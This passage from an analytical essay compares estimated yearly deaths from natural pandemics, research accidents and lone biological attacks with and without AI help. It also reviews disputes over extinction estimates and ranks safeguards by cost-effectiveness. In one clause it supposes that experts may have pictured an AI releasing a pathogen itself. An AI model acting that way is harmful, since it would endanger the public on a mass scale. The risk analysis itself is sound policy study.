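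Even a small increase in risky research could add about as much risk as AI's help for lone attackers. If AI led to 10 percent more risky experiments of equal danger, it would add 0.01 to 0.05 percentage points to the working estimate for a research-related pandemic with at least 10 million deaths. In Righetti's main AI scenario, lone attackers add about 0.04 points at the same death threshold. But if AI also led to safer methods that made each experiment 10 percent less likely to cause a pandemic, the total risk from these experiments would fall by 1 percent.

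## Putting the risks side by side

Most research on attacks counts events with at least 10,000 deaths, and most research on pandemics uses thresholds in the millions. The table below therefore gives the yearly probability of events with at least 10,000 deaths and of events with at least 10 million. "Lone attacks" are attacks by individuals or very small groups, including trained scientists.

| Source | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 10 million deaths | Range for 10 million | Expected deaths per year | Evidence |
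|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | about 14% | 1–2% | 0.5–4% | 250,000 (record since 1950) to 2.5 million (simulations) | Fair: several events, three methods |
| Research-related pandemics | not converted (1.3% for any size) | 0.1–0.5% | 0.01–1% | 20,000–100,000, if each kills 20 million | Weak: one probable event, leaving out COVID-19 |
| Lone attacks without AI | 0.15% | about 0.008% | 0.001–0.07% | 8,000 | Poor: no events, and the number of attempts is a guess |
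| Lone attacks with AI that meets both of Righetti's conditions | 1.05% | about 0.05% | 0.008–0.6% | 58,000 | Poor, and conditional |

The 14 percent combines results from two simulations by Madhav and colleagues: a 6.8 percent yearly chance of a respiratory outbreak with more than 80,000 deaths, and an 8.1 percent yearly chance of a haemorrhagic fever epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. It is the chance of at least one of these happening in a year, assuming they are independent. The true chance of an outbreak with at least 10,000 deaths should be slightly higher, because this figure leaves out respiratory outbreaks that kill between 10,000 and 80,000 people.

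No similar conversion is possible for research accidents. The 1.3 percent comes from one event, the 1977 influenza, whose death toll is poorly known. The expected deaths depend on an assumed average of 20 million per pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, cites estimates of 4 million to 80 million deaths if an unmodified influenza virus escaped, and up to a billion for some modified pathogens.

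The figures for lone attacks that kill 10 million people are extrapolations, based on the assumption that about 5 percent of the epidemics in Righetti's model would be that large. The expected deaths are means derived from his published ranges, so they are higher than the medians in his summary.

The last row isn't an estimate of the present risk. Applying the 2025 novice trial's result to Righetti's model adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the 0.15 percent. The figure for late-2026 models probably lies between the last two rows, but nobody has measured it.

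The table has no row for attacks by states, although they may be more common than lone attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of actual or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. Many took place during wars between great powers, and most predate the treaty that bans such weapons, so the rate may be lower today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie guess that the chance of a state attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people is 1 percent each year. That is about the same as the chance of a lone attack with 10,000 deaths in the AI scenario.

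### Inputs that change the order

If COVID-19 came from research, the first two rows could change places. Its 14.8 million excess deaths account for about 195,000 of the 250,000 yearly deaths from natural pandemics since 1950. Moving those deaths to the second row would leave only 55,000 a year in the first. A count that starts in 1900 depends less on the origin of COVID-19 because it includes the 1918 influenza. In that count, natural pandemics would still average about 290,000 deaths a year, compared with 120,000 for research.

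For lone attacks, the number of people who would try matters most. If science graduates and people without science degrees were a tenth as willing to try as Righetti assumes, the expected toll in his AI scenario would fall from 58,000 to about 15,000 a year. If they were ten times as willing, it would rise to almost half a million, more than the historical average for natural pandemics. Known plots fit the lower figure much better. Even in the high case, the yearly chance of an attack that killed 10 million people would be about 0.5 percent, below the estimate for natural pandemics.

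Progress in AI could raise the risk from lone attacks from well below that of research accidents to about the same level, as the last two rows show. The risk might rise further if AI also helped people find new pathogens. For that case, Righetti gives a median of about 50,000 deaths a year, with a 90 percent range of 3,000 to 984,000. If the results follow a lognormal curve, as assumed for the table, the mean is roughly 240,000, close to the historical average for natural pandemics.

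The assumed size of the worst events is also the main reason the two estimates for natural pandemics differ tenfold. Estimates for attacks are just as sensitive to it. If one in a hundred epidemics from lone attacks killed a billion people, the AI scenario would have about 105,000 more expected deaths a year, nearly tripling its total. There is hardly any evidence for or against such an assumption.

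### The dispute over human extinction

Some researchers think engineered pathogens matter most because they could kill everyone. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also consider engineered pathogens the greater threat to humanity's survival, but most of their estimates are far lower than Ord's.

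This table converts several estimates into expected deaths per year, assuming that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. This assumption overstates the deaths implied by Ord's figures, since some people would survive a collapse.

| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pathogens | Existential catastrophe within a century | 3.3% | 2.7 million |
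| 2008 conference survey, engineered pathogens | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 1.7 million |
| 2022 tournament, biorisk experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any pathogen | 1.01% | 1 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extinction within a century | 0.014% | 11,000 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, any pathogen | 0.012% | 12,000 |
| Ord, natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.01% | 8,000 |
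| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, risky research | Extinction within a century | 0.00016–0.008% | 130–6,400 |

The common claim that natural pandemics cause most expected deaths while engineered ones cause most of the extinction risk can be true only if the extinction risk is fairly small. If that risk is 1 in 30 per century, engineered pathogens would cause about as many expected deaths as natural pandemics do in the simulations, even without counting future generations. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, even the lower figure for natural pandemics is about 20 times the expected deaths from engineered pathogens.

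**Natural pathogens are very unlikely to cause extinction.** The main evidence is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

The reasoning is the same as for any event that has never happened. If the yearly chance of human extinction were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The lower of these two bounds, 1 in 87,000 per year, is about 1 in 870 per century.

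Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, which is much older, gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* reports this figure and the researcher Seth Baum's objection that it does not account for how fragile modern civilisation may be. Early humans did not depend on power grids or global trade in food, so their survival is weak evidence of whether a modern society could recover from a collapse.

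Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects that Ord never gives a positive argument for a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. The survival record only sets an upper limit, and the true risk could be many orders of magnitude lower. Thorstad adds that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would lead to even one existential catastrophe. One reply is that the repeats should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which could be far deadlier than COVID-19. The comparison also overstates the rate of catastrophe that Ord's figure implies, which is one in roughly 50,000 pandemics if there are about five pandemics a century.

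Thorstad is right that an upper bound is not an estimate, and his objection weakens Ord's number for natural risk. But if natural risk is lower than Ord thinks, engineered pathogens account for a larger share of the total, so the objection doesn't weaken the claim that they account for most of it.

**Engineered pathogens could be much worse than natural ones.** Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that natural selection often forces a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads, which deliberate design might avoid. They also list reasons to doubt that a disease could cause extinction, including that it would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction on its own, but does not rule it out for engineered organisms. In 2024 leading biologists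 called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because immune systems might fail to stop them.

Thorstad replies that much of Ord's evidence concerns smaller disasters. Laboratory escapes and experiments with influenza show that research could cause a pandemic like that of 1918, which humanity survived. The worst case modelled in the US government's assessment of such research was 80 million deaths. A reader of Thorstad's post answered that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it is today. Nobody can have direct evidence about 2085, so this is a fair reason not to rely only on the record, but it doesn't support choosing 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000.

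**Somebody would build and release such a pathogen.** Ord points to the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height, and suggests that states might develop an extinction-level pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad responds by quoting an expert who says the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He adds that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons.

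Ord says the Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted to destroy humanity, but Thorstad says this is false. ÓhÉigeartaigh says the cult wanted to kill everyone except its own members. Its biological attacks failed, so it is better evidence that such motives can exist than that people who have them can succeed. This premise seems the weakest of the three because it requires the same group to have a rare motive and extraordinary ability.

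### Where the extinction numbers come from

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use three methods and describe the results as rough guesses. The simplest method is a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimates were 0.05 percent for extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from an engineered one. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

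Their model of risky research starts with a 0.016 to 0.8 percent yearly chance that such research causes a pandemic, including through deliberate misuse. They assume that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The estimate for terrorism extends a power law fitted to past attacks. Under this law, the share of attacks with at least x deaths is x^−0.5, so multiplying x by 100 cuts the share to a tenth. Assuming one attack a year, the annual chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people is about 1.4 in 100,000. The estimate also assumes that a tenth of such attacks would end in extinction.

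The extinction figure from this model deserves very little weight because the model's curve doesn't match the historical record. The curve predicts a biological attack with at least 100 deaths every ten years on average, or five between 1970 and 2019. The Global Terrorism Database records only nine deaths from all biological attacks in those years. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the paper uses "casualties" and deaths interchangeably. It gives Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, but nearly all of those people survived.

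These two models also don't support the claim that engineered pathogens dominate. Their estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens over a century range from 0.00016 to 0.014 percent, compared with Ord's 0.01 percent for natural pandemics. Engineered pathogens clearly dominate only if future technology makes them much more dangerous than past data suggest, which is a reasonable worry but a judgement about the future.

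The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve such judgements by having forecasters debate each other. It ran from June to October and involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any pathogen by 2100 at 0.012 percent, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1.01 percent, 84 times as high. Ord's estimate is about three times the experts' figure and 275 times the superforecasters'.

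Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, gives several reasons for caution. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts may have been unusually worried. Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on short-term questions. The organisers also kept the extinction questions out of the main debate because of concerns about spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody had to explain or defend those answers to other participants.

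The two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific causes, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons, though they disagreed widely about extinction. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each cause. The experts may also have had other causes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. Until forecasters can explain this mismatch, neither 0.012 percent nor 1.01 percent is a good basis for a precise calculation.

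### How much future generations count

Even a tiny extinction risk can outweigh everything else if the lives of future people count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity could otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, which gives 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. They then calculate:

cost per life-year = cost ÷ (expected number of events × life-years lost per event × share of risk removed)

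One analysis is based on spending $250 billion over a century on stronger health systems, with the assumption that this would cut the extinction risk by 1 percent. In its research model, each year of life saved would cost between $31 and $1,600. Preventing attacks with tens of thousands of deaths would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved, even if the risk of such attacks fell by 20 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* similarly argues that work to prevent the gravest outcomes should get more money and attention.

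Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like this overstate the value of reducing the risk. If humanity faces other serious dangers in every later century, surviving this century gains far fewer than 1.6 million years. Even a small chance of a very long future could keep the average gain high, but a result that depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit may be a poor guide for a public budget.

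The result is much less striking for someone who gives less weight to the distant future. With a 5 percent yearly discount rate, which counts benefits less the later they arrive, the cost in the research model rises to between $330,000 and $16 million per year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary healthcare would then be a better use of money. How biological risks rank therefore depends partly on how much weight to give the future, an ethical choice that better data cannot settle.

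### Common errors in comparisons

Figures with different thresholds are easy to compare by mistake. Righetti's 1.05 percent for attacks with AI is for epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, while the 1 to 2 percent for natural pandemics is for those with at least 10 million. At the same threshold, natural events are roughly 13 to 40 times as likely. Two figures are directly comparable only if they use the same minimum toll, cover the same period, and both count either deaths or casualties. Extinction estimates can also differ in what they count. Williams lists Ord's estimate beside a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that includes any fall in population of more than 95 percent, which could leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

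Another mistake is to read a conditional estimate as a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a yearly risk of 1.5 percent if AI reaches certain capabilities. The overall risk also depends on how likely that condition is. If there were a 20 percent chance that AI met Righetti's two conditions, and the baseline applied otherwise, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 1.05 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.33 percent. Phrases such as "absent further mitigations" are also conditions, because companies and governments may respond before the risk reaches that level.

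Double counting is harder to notice, because each number can be correct on its own. The upper estimate of 0.8 percent in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's research model includes deliberate misuse, so adding it to an estimate for attacks would count some attacks twice. The last two rows of the main table are alternatives, so adding them would also be a mistake. A good check is to pick a few real or imagined events and see how many rows each one falls into.

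The last common mistake is to treat a test score as evidence of an attack, or even of the ability to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes o3's high score on the Virology Capabilities Test and the lack of clear uplift in the novice trial. Both results are right, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. A reader should ask whether people did physical work, whether the study had a comparison group, and how many people would want to use the skill for harm.

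The opposite error is to treat a disappointing trial as conclusive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, warns against assuming that today's obstacles will last. One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models from 2022.

### What the ranking means for safeguards

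Some safeguards work whatever the origin of an outbreak, while others address only one part of the problem:

| Safeguard | Natural pandemics | Research accidents | Lone attacks without AI | Risk added by AI to lone attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and treatments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean indoor air | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne |
| Early detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
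| Laboratory rules | No | Yes | Some, by limiting access | Some, by limiting access |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Little | Yes | Yes |
| AI model safeguards | No | Little | No | Yes |

The general measures have an advantage when nobody knows which source will cause the next pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. If deaths from natural pandemics fell by the same share, this would save 50,000 lives a year, about as many as would be lost because of AI in Righetti's main scenario. The $250 billion programme would cost an average of $2.5 billion a year, or about $50,000 for each life saved. These figures depend on an assumption about how well such systems work rather than a trial.

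General measures may also discourage attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, because attackers have less to gain if a country can contain an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base a strategy on this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*. Such deterrence seems more likely to work on states and organised groups than on a lone attacker with delusions.

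These measures can fail too. BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks in cities, often raised false alarms because of harmless natural microbes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each false alarm made people less likely to trust the next one. Vaccines and treatments might also work less well against a pathogen designed to resist them, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would cut extinction risk by only 1 percent.

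Narrower safeguards can still be excellent value if they are cheap and effective. Transformer reported in early 2026 that US law did not require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, although two senators had introduced a bill to require it. David Manheim, who studies such risks, told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Screening is an example, since it works the same way whether or not a customer used a chatbot.

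The largest risk isn't necessarily the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose a government has another $100 million a year and can choose between two programmes. The expected deaths come from the main table, using the lower figure for natural pandemics, the middle of the range for research accidents and the AI scenario for attacks. The reductions are invented:

| Programme | Expected deaths it could affect | Reduction | Lives saved per year |
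|---|---|---|---|
| More vaccine production | 368,000 (every source) | 0.5% | 1,840 |
| Better screening of DNA orders | 58,000 (lone attacks) | 5% | 2,900 |

Screening saves more lives even though it addresses less than a sixth of the total. But if AI adds no risk, the toll from lone attacks is 8,000 and screening saves only 400 lives a year, while vaccine production still saves 1,590. The better choice depends on how much each programme would reduce the risk and how likely the AI scenario is. A government that doubts the scenario has good reason to put vaccine production first, since its value hardly depends on whether AI adds risk.
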